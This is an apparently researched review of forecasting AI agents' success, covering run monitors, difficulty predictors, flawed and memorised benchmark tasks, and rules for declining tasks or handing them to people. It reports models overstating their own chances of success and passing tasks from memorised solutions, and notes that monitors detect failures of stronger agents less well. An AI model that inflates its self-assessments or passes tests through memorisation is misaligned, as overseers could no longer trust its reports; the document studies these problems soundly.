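The failures of stronger models may be harder to spot. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined runs by 17 models on a benchmark covering ten kinds of work. A monitor's within-task AUROC tended to be lower when the model it watched was more capable (correlation −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

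The figures for individual models are unreliable because the data contained only 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure by the same model on the same task, or about 60 pairs per model. But the Llama agents showed the same trend, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.64 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 for the one with 405 billion.

One possible reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, for example by repeating a command that has already failed. A strong agent may work sensibly throughout and still misread one requirement, an error that only the hidden tests reveal. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not have caused the decline. If it did, monitors tested on older agents will look better than they would on current ones.

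### The same problem in mathematical reasoning

Three of these studies, including *Continue or Restart?*, share an author, Wesley Assunção, and two use the same 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, so they are not fully independent. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) provides separate evidence from models that reason without using tools.

Earlier work had suggested that a model's activations after only a few tokens of reasoning can be used to predict whether its answer will be right. Bulut first tested how well a predictor could do without any of the reasoning, using 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Predicting whether each answer was right from the model's other answers to the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other answer.

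Bulut tested a probe directly, using 128 maths problems that a smaller model had answered 256 times each. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in an earlier study. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, so the probe had mostly detected which problem the model was working on. The within-problem AUROC stayed near 0.5 at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

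A second probe, trained after removing the average difference between problems, detected a weak signal. Its within-problem AUROC rose from 0.49 after four tokens to 0.56 after 32. Further probes fitted to individual problems showed that most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. For two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. So there can be an early sign of failure when a normally reliable model makes an unusual mistake, but this was rare in the data.

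Bulut also points out that leaving each answer out of its own forecast can distort these scores. Suppose a model gets five of ten answers right, and the forecast for each answer is the success rate of the other nine. Each right answer then gets a forecast of 4/9 and each wrong one gets 5/9, so the within-problem AUROC is 0 purely because of the arithmetic. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this in their within-task comparison by giving all runs the same average.

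### Signals that appear later in a run

A defender of monitoring could reply that the first few turns are too early to judge. In both successful and failed runs, an agent's early work is mostly reading files and looking for the relevant code.

Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. The same runs were compared throughout, so the rise did not come from short runs dropping out.

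Srinivasan and colleagues found that the signal took longer to appear in Qwen3-Coder's runs.

| Tokens in the record | Runs still going | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nearly all | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 93% | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 60,000 | 23% | 0.56 |

By 20,000 tokens, the agents had run a test in 88% of the runs still going and edited code in a third of them, so they had done more than read files. The researchers also trained a small language model on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should have taught it to look for differences between runs. At 20,000 tokens, its within-task AUROC was still 0.50, no better than chance.

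Researchers measured how much of the reference solution the agent's edits overlapped at the end of a run. Even with the reference solution available, this measure only moderately distinguished successes from failures on the same task (AUROC 0.62), perhaps because a patch can change the right lines in the wrong way or solve the problem elsewhere in the code.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes timing into account. It reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages, and the number of required tests the code passed along the way.

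With the alarm set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens for each of four models. For the model with the largest saving, a rule based only on run length saved 11.4%, so the monitor had learned more than to flag long runs. But the runs covered many different tasks and the monitor could read the issue, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising hard tasks. The savings therefore don't measure how well the monitor can distinguish between two runs of the same task.

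Late warnings are also less useful than early ones, because the agent has already spent much of the money that stopping would have saved.

### Why task-level forecasts survive

A within-task AUROC of 0.50 is a serious weakness in a monitor but unavoidable for a pre-execution forecast. An engineer with a hundred bugs and enough money for ten runs needs to compare different tasks. If one agent will do all the work, a pooled AUROC for that agent measures how well a forecast makes those comparisons. Once a run has started, the engineer needs evidence from the run itself, because the task is equally difficult whether the run is going well or badly.

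For the same reason, a monitor is worth using only if it predicts the outcome better than a good forecast based on the task alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared information about the task with information from the run in the data from 17 models.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Other attempts at the task by the same model | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Full record of the current run | 0.726 | 0.211 |
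| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

The full record of the run improved the ranking slightly and left the Brier score unchanged. The model's earlier results on the same task were much more informative.

That comparison favours the task-level forecast, because someone with a new bug has no earlier attempts to consult. For Qwen3-Coder, which solved about 48% of its runs, a forecaster who knew the true success rate on each task would have a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting the average. The difficulty oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.974, while a simple predictor using only the issue text and repository name reached 0.616 on unseen tasks. The task settles most of the outcome for this agent, but simple descriptions of a new task contain only a small part of the information that the oracle gets from repeated attempts.

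## Whether forecasts hold for new benchmarks, new models and flawed tasks

Most predictors that use a task's description were trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. An engineer with a private codebase has no such benchmark, and neither does a designer whose draft tasks no agent has attempted. To help them, a predictor has to work on a held-out benchmark, a set of tasks from a source that was not in its training data.

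### Training on three benchmarks and testing on a fourth

Ge and colleagues trained their predictor on three of their four coding benchmarks and used it to forecast agents' results on the fourth. The fourth was SWE-bench Pro in one test and GSO, the benchmark about making programs faster, in the other.

| Basis of the forecast | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate on the other benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.637 |
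| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings by language models | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

These AUROCs are lower than on familiar benchmarks, where the ratings alone reached 0.743 on Pro and 0.778 on GSO. Adding embeddings to the ratings helped slightly on familiar benchmarks but made the forecasts worse on new ones.

The ratings still beat the baseline in the first row by more than 0.1, but part of this gain may not come from predicting task difficulty. A model's raw success rate depends on which benchmarks it attempted and with which scaffold. The predictor uses ability scores that correct for this, so it might beat the baseline even if it gave every task the same difficulty. Ge and colleagues call the predicted difficulties a "coarse first estimate" to refine once some agents have tried the new tasks.

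Ge and colleagues left out agents whose model or scaffold was missing from the training data, because the method can't score them. They also didn't hold out SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, because many of the models and scaffolds tested on those two appear nowhere else.

Someone with a new agent can estimate its ability by running it on tasks of known difficulty. The most informative task is one the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, because a near-certain success or failure reveals little. Ge and colleagues simulated this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents whose models and scaffolds they had already scored separately. Adding the two scores gave a starting estimate of ability, before any runs, that was off by 0.79 on average. Without the starting estimate, it took about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy, and after about 40 tasks the starting estimate made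 no difference.

An error of 0.79 is large enough that it would turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 69% or 31%. An entirely new model may therefore need a few dozen runs before its forecasts are very useful.

### Learning a benchmark's habits

Krsteski and Meyer held out each of their 17 benchmarks in turn. The rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty fell from 0.399 on familiar benchmarks to 0.225 on new ones. For predictions based on embeddings of a model's reasoning about the task, it fell from 0.107 to 0.017.

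In a related test, they gave the same features to four statistical methods.

| Method | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.451 | 0.295 |
| Ridge regression | 0.454 | 0.277 |
| XGBoost | 0.453 | 0.190 |
| Random forest | 0.475 | 0.130 |

The random forest was the best method on familiar benchmarks and the worst on new ones. On a new benchmark, it put two tasks in the right order 54.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for linear regression and 50% for guessing.

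A likely explanation is that the random forest learned a separate rule for each benchmark. Suppose longer task descriptions contain more requirements in one benchmark, which makes the tasks harder, but more hints in another, which makes them easier. The forest can tell the two benchmarks apart by the format of their text and apply the right rule to each. On a third benchmark, it applies the rule from whichever one the new text happens to resemble. Linear regression has only one weight for length, so it can learn only a tendency that holds across the training benchmarks.

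Random forests also did best at predicting solvers' running times, but those tests drew new problems from the same sources as the training problems. A good score on such tests is weak evidence that a predictor will work elsewhere. Linear probes fitted to factual questions, for example, failed on maths.

Results also varied widely between held-out benchmarks. Linear regression's correlation averaged 0.295 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so its forecasts could be fairly good on one new benchmark and useless on the next. A user with no results from a new benchmark wouldn't know which to expect.

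Predictors do better when the new tasks closely resemble the ones they were trained on. Lee and colleagues trained a predictor on SWE-bench and used it to predict the difficulty of 300 tasks from SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of GitHub issues. The rank correlation was 0.476, somewhat below the 0.54 to 0.62 they got when the held-out tasks also came from SWE-bench. But all of these tasks were Python repairs, and the predictor could use the reference patches and tests.

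### Rating tasks on general scales

The most encouraging results come from Zhou and colleagues, who designed 18 rating scales to mean the same thing in every benchmark. Each level of a scale has a written description and examples, and a model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requires level 2, and the model solves 90.5% of the set. Many questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, require around level 4 or 5, and the model solves 13.3% of that part.

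Unlike difficulty scores learned from other models' results, these ratings come from the question itself, so they don't change when new models appear.

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings on unfamiliar material by holding out whole tasks (such as one type of chemistry question) and then whole benchmarks. The table shows average AUROCs for forecasting the success of 15 models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
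|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on general scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On new benchmarks, the ratings were better than the trained language model at ranking successes above failures and were much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with the model's 0.121.

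Forecasts from word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks. Holding benchmarks out could partly explain this. Removing an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so a predictor that has learned little beyond averages forecasts too low a success rate for that benchmark.

The ratings lost more accuracy on new benchmarks for models that reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. They suggest that the data contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. This is a concern for predicting agents' success, because most agents now run on reasoning models.

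Zhou and colleagues' AUROC of 0.747 is not directly comparable with Krsteski and Meyer's 0.225. The measures differ, and Krsteski and Meyer scored the order of tasks within each benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues used benchmarks of very different difficulty: GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the questions correctly in one about dates and 27.2% in one about chemistry. Some of their AUROC probably comes from forecasting lower success on chemistry questions than on questions about dates. That is useful to someone choosing between different kinds of work, but less useful to an engineer choosing between similar bugs.

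Nor do results on single questions show whether general scales capture the messiness of long tasks.

### Faulty tests and missing information

A task's tests may reject a correct solution, and even a perfect measure of the skill the task requires can't predict that. To examine this problem, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

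The audit found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't requested in the issue. Another 5.1% had other serious flaws.

One task was to make a Python tool show type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

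A forecaster that sees only the issue and the repository can't identify these tasks. It can only lower all its forecasts to allow for the usual share of flawed tasks. A forecaster with access to the tests might notice the unexplained function name. An engineer with a new bug faces a similar problem when the request leaves out something the reviewer will insist on.

Flaws can also make a task easier. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of tasks covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete solutions could pass. About 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, so even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach the best score of 80.3%.

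As agents improve, flawed tasks make up more of their remaining failures. A predictor trained on the failures of strong agents may therefore partly learn which tasks have faulty tests. This would improve its score on other tasks from the same benchmark but would not help it forecast success on a real bug.

### Memorised solutions

A model can also pass a task because it saw the solution in training. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

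One task, django-14725, concerns the Django web framework. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The task is nearly impossible without this knowledge and much easier with it, so no single difficulty score fits every model.

Another Django task, django-11451, is to stop the login code from querying the database when there is no username. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential change from memory when given the task's name and part of its description.

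Krsteski and Meyer used these two tasks to show how a difficulty predictor might help find flaws. They subtracted the predicted difficulty from the difficulty that agents' results implied:

residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

Both are in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. A positive residual means agents found the task harder than predicted, which could be a sign of missing information or faulty tests. A negative residual means they found it easier, perhaps because they had memorised the solution.

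| Task | Predicted | Observed | Residual | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | 0.05 | 1.46 | +1.41 | 9% |
| django-11451 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −0.56 | 72% |

The predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, although agents were eight times as likely to solve the second. Both residuals have the expected sign but are weak evidence for the method. With a correlation of about 0.4 between predictions and observations, residuals would typically be about 0.9 in either direction. If they follow a bell curve, about 6% of tasks would have a residual of at least +1.41, and more than a quarter would have one of −0.56 or lower. The first task might deserve a closer look, but the second would not stand out.

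The method also needs results from agents that have already attempted the task, so it can find flaws but not forecast their effects.

### Telling a flawed task from a hard one

With results from enough models, researchers may be able to tell flawed questions from hard ones by looking at which models fail. Strong models should match the official answer more often than weak ones when a question is hard, but less often when the official answer is wrong.

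Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. They used a version of the item response model with more parameters:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. The chance that a very weak model matches the official answer is c, and the chance that a very strong one does is d. Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice for each question, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is probably wrong.

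The test covered 114 models and seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and comparisons between answers. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels according to a separate review by strong language models.

This would probably work less well on coding tasks. Weak models sometimes choose a wrong official answer by chance, which helps produce the falling curve. But if a coding task's tests require a function name that nobody could guess, weak and strong agents all fail, and the task looks the same as one that is too hard.

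### When forecasts go out of date

A forecast that is accurate at first can be badly wrong a few months later. For example, forecasts calibrated to the best early model on SWE-bench Pro would have been 57 percentage points too low, on average, for the best model eight months later.

The order of difficulty changes much less. On SWE-bench Verified, the order for earlier agents closely matched the order for later ones. An old predictor may therefore still rank tasks well even when its probabilities are far too low, and a few results from a current agent could be used to correct them.

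Lee and colleagues made this kind of correction using results from two agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, then compared the corrected predictions with other agents' results. Of the four sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified was the one where the predictions ranked tasks most accurately, with a correlation of 0.62, but it also had the largest average error in predicted failure rate, at 25 percentage points. Among tasks with predicted failure rates of 40% to 60%, the median actual rate was 24%. One likely reason is that many of the other agents used newer and stronger models than the two used for the correction.

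Tasks also change over time, so forecasts can go out of date even for a model that stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran 19 open models on 12 datasets whose questions had dates, including news, patents and medical papers. They used each model's score on questions from one period to predict its score on later questions. The error grew steadily with the gap between the periods. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that regularly adds new problems, predictions for the next month were more than twice as far off when they used year-old problems instead of month-old ones.

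Scores don't always fall on newer questions. GPT-5.6 was worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news articles. A general rule such as "subtract five points a year" would therefore have made some forecasts worse.

Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. On LiveCodeBench, using only the latest month reduced it by 45%. Thomas and colleagues predicted average scores rather than success on individual tasks, and their models answered questions rather than working as agents. But it is easy to apply the same approach to an agent by giving its recent runs more weight when setting the average level of its forecasts.

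## When an agent should decline a task or hand it to a person

Even a forecast that stays accurate on new tasks is useful only if it can change a decision. The simplest such decision is whether an agent should attempt a given task.

### The attempt threshold

Suppose a success is worth V, a failure causes a loss of L, and the run costs c either way. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from an attempt is

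pV − (1 − p)L − c

Declining gains nothing, so the agent should attempt the task when this is above zero, which means

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

If a repair is worth $100, a run costs $10, and a bad patch wastes $50 of an engineer's time, the agent should attempt the repair only when its chance of success is above 40%. If a bad patch would instead cause a $900 outage, the threshold is 91%. A forecast of 70% would justify an attempt in the first case but not the second.

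If success gains 1 (V), failure loses 1 (L) and there is no running cost, an agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 50%. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average but succeeded 22% of the time. Its forecasts imply an average gain of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per task, but its actual success rate would produce an average loss of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

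Recalibration would stop the losses. Gemini's forecasts were nearly all the same, so recalibrating them would move nearly all of them to about 22%, and the agent would decline everything and break even. If success were worth 5 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 17%, so the agent would accept everything and gain 0.32 per task. However well calibrated they are, forecasts that do not distinguish between tasks only let the agent accept every task or decline every task. With perfect forecasts, the agent would gain 0.22 per task at even stakes and 1.10 if success were worth 5.

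### Ranking near the threshold

GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts varied more than Gemini's. It solved 35% of its tasks, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62. Suppose these forecasts follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, and someone has recalibrated them perfectly. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the agent should attempt only about 7% of the tasks. It would succeed on 55% of those and gain less than one cent per task offered.

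If a success earned $1.30 and a failure cost $0.70, the threshold would be 35%, in the middle of the agent's corrected forecasts. The agent would attempt just under half of the tasks and gain about eight cents per task offered, compared with nothing if it accepted them all. The same forecasts are worth over ten times as much here because many more of them are close enough to the threshold to affect the decision.

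Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025). They simulated contracts for short Python tasks, half of which each model could solve. A model gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. If GPT-4.1 had acted on its stated forecasts, it would have accepted every contract and broken even. If it had accepted only contracts with forecasts above the best threshold for its actual results, it would have earned about ten cents per contract, compared with 50 cents for a perfect forecaster. When the researchers made the tasks mostly easy or mostly hard, using the models' forecasts to choose contracts was no better than accepting or declining all of them, even after recalibration.

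### Giving the task to a person instead

Often the alternative to an attempt by the agent is an attempt by a person, who also costs money and can also fail. If the person succeeds with probability h and costs k, the agent is the better choice when

p > h − (k − c) / (V + L)

Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $100, and the agent's run costs $10. An engineer who costs $60 would succeed 90% of the time. Running the agent is better than leaving the task undone if its chance of success is above 55%, but better than using the engineer only if that chance is above 65%. At 60%, the agent would gain $10 on average and the engineer $20. If the engineer cost $90, the engineer would lose $10 on average, so the choice would be between running the agent and leaving the task undone.

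*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior agent partway through. The junior should do so when its chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × cost per step)/L

where q is the senior's success rate and γ is the cost of passing the task on. If q is 95%, passing the task on costs a tenth as much as a failure, and each of the 20 remaining steps costs 0.5% as much as a failure, the threshold is 95%. It falls to 85% by the end of the run, because there are no more steps to save by stopping.

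### Chow's rule

Researchers in pattern recognition studied the same choice long before language models. A program that reads handwriting, for example, can reject an unclear character and leave it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the program should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. This is the threshold for handing over to a person if the person is always right and a correct answer earns no extra reward. If using a person's time is a fifth as bad as making an error, the program should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

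*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that deciding whether to answer does not require knowing the exact probability of being correct. With a threshold of 80%, a program answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%. A predictor therefore only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold, which can be easier than estimating every probability well.

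Chow's rule requires the probabilities to be right near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent that is overconfident about web design but not about databases might similarly need a different threshold for each kind of work.

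### Risk and coverage

A manager who can't quantify the harm from a failure can still require that at most one in ten accepted tasks fail. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) start with such a limit and look for a rule that meets it while accepting as many cases as possible. This approach is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for accepting a case changes.

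The four tasks in the earlier scoring example had forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent succeeded on the first and third.

| Accept forecasts of at least | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 50% |

The curve depends only on how the forecasts rank the tasks, so lowering every forecast by the same amount would not change it. Random forecasts would give a flat curve on average.

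*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a household agent that, before training, succeeded on 20% of all its tasks, 36% of the half in which it had the highest early confidence, and 56% of the top quarter. If each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one, attempting the top half would lose an average of 28 cents per task, while attempting only the top quarter would earn 11 cents. The agent could therefore use its confidence to make a profit, but only by declining three-quarters of its tasks.

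### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses only the program's confidence, so it can assign cases wrongly when the person also makes mistakes. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A doctor may be even less reliable on these tumours, in which case handing them over would lead to more errors.

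Suppose half of the cases are of this kind, with these invented accuracies:

| Cases | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 60% | 50% |
| Other | 80% | 95% |

If the model handed the doctor every case where it was less than 70% sure, the doctor would get the tumours without pigment, and 65% of the diagnoses would be right. Giving the doctor the pigmented tumours instead would get 77.5% right. The confidence rule would do worse than either the model alone, at 70%, or the doctor alone, at 72.5%.

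Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer as an alternative to ordinary rejection. The model trains on a doctor's past decisions as well as the correct answers, and learns to hand cases to the doctor when the doctor is likely to do better. They prove that the two methods are equivalent when the doctor's expected error is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when asking an expert is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also show why training the model and the deferral rule together can help. If an expert handles one group of cases perfectly, a simple model should concentrate on the others. A model trained alone would try to fit both groups and might do badly on each. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions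 to several experts.

A coding agent's hardest tasks are not always the best ones to hand to a person, because the person may well fail too. People succeeded in only about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks. A rule for when to hand over a task needs a forecast of the person's success as well as the agent's, and studies of coding agents rarely include one for the person.

### Nine contracts

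The contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues tested whether models decide well when they can decline. The researchers took 271 short Python tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a row of nine, and they ran a trial for each. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit this pattern.)

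At each position, half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted or declined all of them would break even on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn $4.50 per trial. The models were told to decline any contract they were not confident about, and warned that accepting one and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to decline more contracts and earned much more by the ninth. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them.

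These gains came mainly from caution. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all, and the other successful models' AUROCs rose only slightly. The average profit per contract in dollars is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, because its gains on the solvable tasks equal its losses on the unsolvable ones. If it instead accepts 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns ten cents per contract. Declining half of the contracts at random would still earn nothing. Caution raised the models' earnings because they could already rank the tasks better than chance, an ability they had barely used when they accepted almost everything.

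### Reasonable choices from inflated forecasts

A model could also lose money if its decisions didn't follow its own forecasts. To check this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

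The decisions also showed risk aversion, meaning that a dollar lost counted more than a dollar gained. If a loss counts one and a half times as much as a gain, the threshold for accepting is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A drop in confidence from 65% to 55% would then turn an acceptance into a refusal. This explains how a modest fall in the forecasts greatly reduced the number of contracts accepted.

The choices were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Suppose a model with a 60% threshold forecasts a 70% chance of success on tasks where its true chance is 40%. It will accept them all and lose an average of 20 cents on each. The choices may have matched the forecasts partly because the models wrote both in the same short reply.

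*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found a similar link in financial research. Agents built on three commercial models (Opus, Sol and Terra) decided whether returns were predictable and gave a probability that their forecasting model would beat a simple benchmark on later data. In all 3,990 runs of the main experiments, they concluded that returns were predictable exactly when this probability was at least 50%. When they reached that conclusion in one set of simulations, they gave average probabilities of 59%, 69% and 66%, but their forecasting models beat the benchmark only 41%, 48% and 35% of the time.

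Newer models still have this bias. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, every model overestimated its average score after reading the log of its own run. The gap ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon.

### When the stakes change

The contract experiment kept the stakes fixed, so it could not show whether models raise their thresholds when failure carries a larger penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

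The models answered almost everything at every penalty from 0.1 to 100, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then made that decision for the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

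The outside rule raised all ten models' scores on this exam by improving their decisions, but it did not correct their inflated confidence. Every score was still below zero, so the models would have scored higher by declining every question.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated these two problems by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its predictions to a person.

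This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and model size did not predict it. For two models it was above 100%, so they would usually ask a person even when told the prediction was certain to be right. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore get many more errors or interruptions even if it kept the same instructions.

The researchers then told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as asking, which makes the best threshold 75%.

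| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy information only | 62% | 65% |
| + costs | 64% | 76% |
| + more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| + costs and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

The percentages show how often the model made the lower-cost choice. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which the training had left out. The training had taught it how to use a forecast but not how to make one, so without the accuracy information it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

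### Asking for missing information

An agent may need only one fact from a person, in which case it doesn't have to hand over the whole task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 tasks. For example, an agent might have to count "quick" pit stops without being told how quick. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing details.

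| Model | Database queries, all details given | Database queries, must ask | Software, all details given | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The figures show how often an agent solved a task at least once in three attempts. Part of the drop comes from the test's design, because an agent had to recover every missing detail to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four missing details would notice all four only 13% of the time. Real requests may leave out fewer details, or ones that a sensible guess can fill in.

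The agents also failed in different ways. On database queries, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, while Gemini asked about 59% but wasted nearly two-thirds of its questions. With training, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

Many of the gaps were invisible at the start. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. A forecast based only on the task's text will therefore often miss the problem that makes the agent fail.

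An agent that asked for help at the first sign of trouble would often do so unnecessarily. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, recorded 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about half, without help, often within a few steps, although recovering from an error does not guarantee that the agent finishes the task.

### Several agents and one busy person

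The downside of asking a person for help also depends on who else needs that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can look for it in old records, ask the person, or carry on with other parts of the task. The model assigns separate penalties for searching, interrupting the person, using the person's time to answer, and delaying the task.

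Each failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed, so at some point asking a person takes less effort than continuing to search. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after three failures, it has an 8% chance.

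An agent with other work to do may be better off asking a person early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. But each question may delay another agent's, so no rule based on one agent's situation alone is always best.

One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask a person, and 0.07% more than the best possible plan. The savings may be smaller in practice, because the model treats the person's answers as always right and the chance of finding each answer in the records as known.

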